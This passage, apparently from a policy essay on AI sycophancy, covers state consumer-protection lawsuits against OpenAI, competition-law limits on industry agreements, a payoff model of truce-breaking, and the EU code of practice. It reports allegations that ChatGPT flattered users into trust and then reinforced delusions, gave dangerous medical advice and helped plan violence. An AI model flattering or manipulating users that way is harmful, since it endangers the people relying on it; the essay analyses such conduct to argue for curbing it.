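The states' lawsuits against OpenAI come closer to addressing sycophancy. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued in their own courts. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the cases rest on state consumer protection laws, which apply to any product. Florida had sued in June, and the Canadian province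 of British Columbia did so in September.

The states could win without settling how agreeable an assistant may be. A court might find only that OpenAI misled people about safety, and the company could then change its advertising without changing its training. Platformer reports that the same legal approach won $942 million from Meta. A judgment of that size against OpenAI would roughly equal ChatGPT's annualized advertising revenue in August 2026. It would bind only OpenAI, though rivals with similar products would have reason to take notice.

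### Agreements among companies

Companies could also agree to limit flattery without waiting for a law. Competition law makes this risky, because it generally forbids competitors to agree on how they will compete. The EU allows exceptions if an agreement brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. US courts are less receptive to the argument that competition itself is harmful. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

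European antitrust cases show what competitors may and may not agree to do. In 1999 the European Commission let the makers of over 90 percent of Europe's washing machines agree to stop producing their least energy-efficient models, reasoning that buyers would save on electricity. But in 2011 it fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever €315 million for fixing detergent prices with Henkel. That cartel began while the three companies were carrying out a joint plan to make detergents better for the environment. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

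An agreement among AI companies would be safer if it resembled the one on washing machines. The companies could publish a common test and a minimum standard that newcomers could also use, while each remained free to be more honest than the standard requires. They shouldn't agree on prices, share plans for new models or promise not to advertise their honesty. Otherwise, an established company might use the standard to exclude a new rival or to stop others from attracting customers by exceeding it.

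Keeping such an agreement is harder than keeping one on advertising. In the payoff table where companies pay to push, a company that breaks a truce earns 60 instead of 50 until its rival responds, and then both earn 40. The prospect of that loss can deter companies from breaking the truce. When pushing harms users but costs the companies nothing, the company that breaks the truce earns 70 until its rival responds, and then both earn 50 again. It gains for a while and loses nothing, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter it. The agreement would need penalties from outside the contest, such as a fine or the loss of a certificate that customers care about.

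Rivals could easily detect open violations, because anyone can test a public assistant. They would find it harder to detect a company that flattered only long-standing users or tried a more flattering version on 5 percent of accounts. To catch such cases, an independent auditor would have to see which versions the company had tested, what it had rewarded in training and why it had chosen the version it released. Rivals shouldn't see those records, because the records would also reveal the company's commercial plans.

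Of the best-known voluntary codes, the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing flattery and persuasion by AI assistants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories commit to assessing the risk of "harmful manipulation" from their most advanced models, which the code describes as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. That description would cover a covert political campaign but not an assistant that praises one person's café plan. The code sets no limit on flattery or on the use of engagement data in training.
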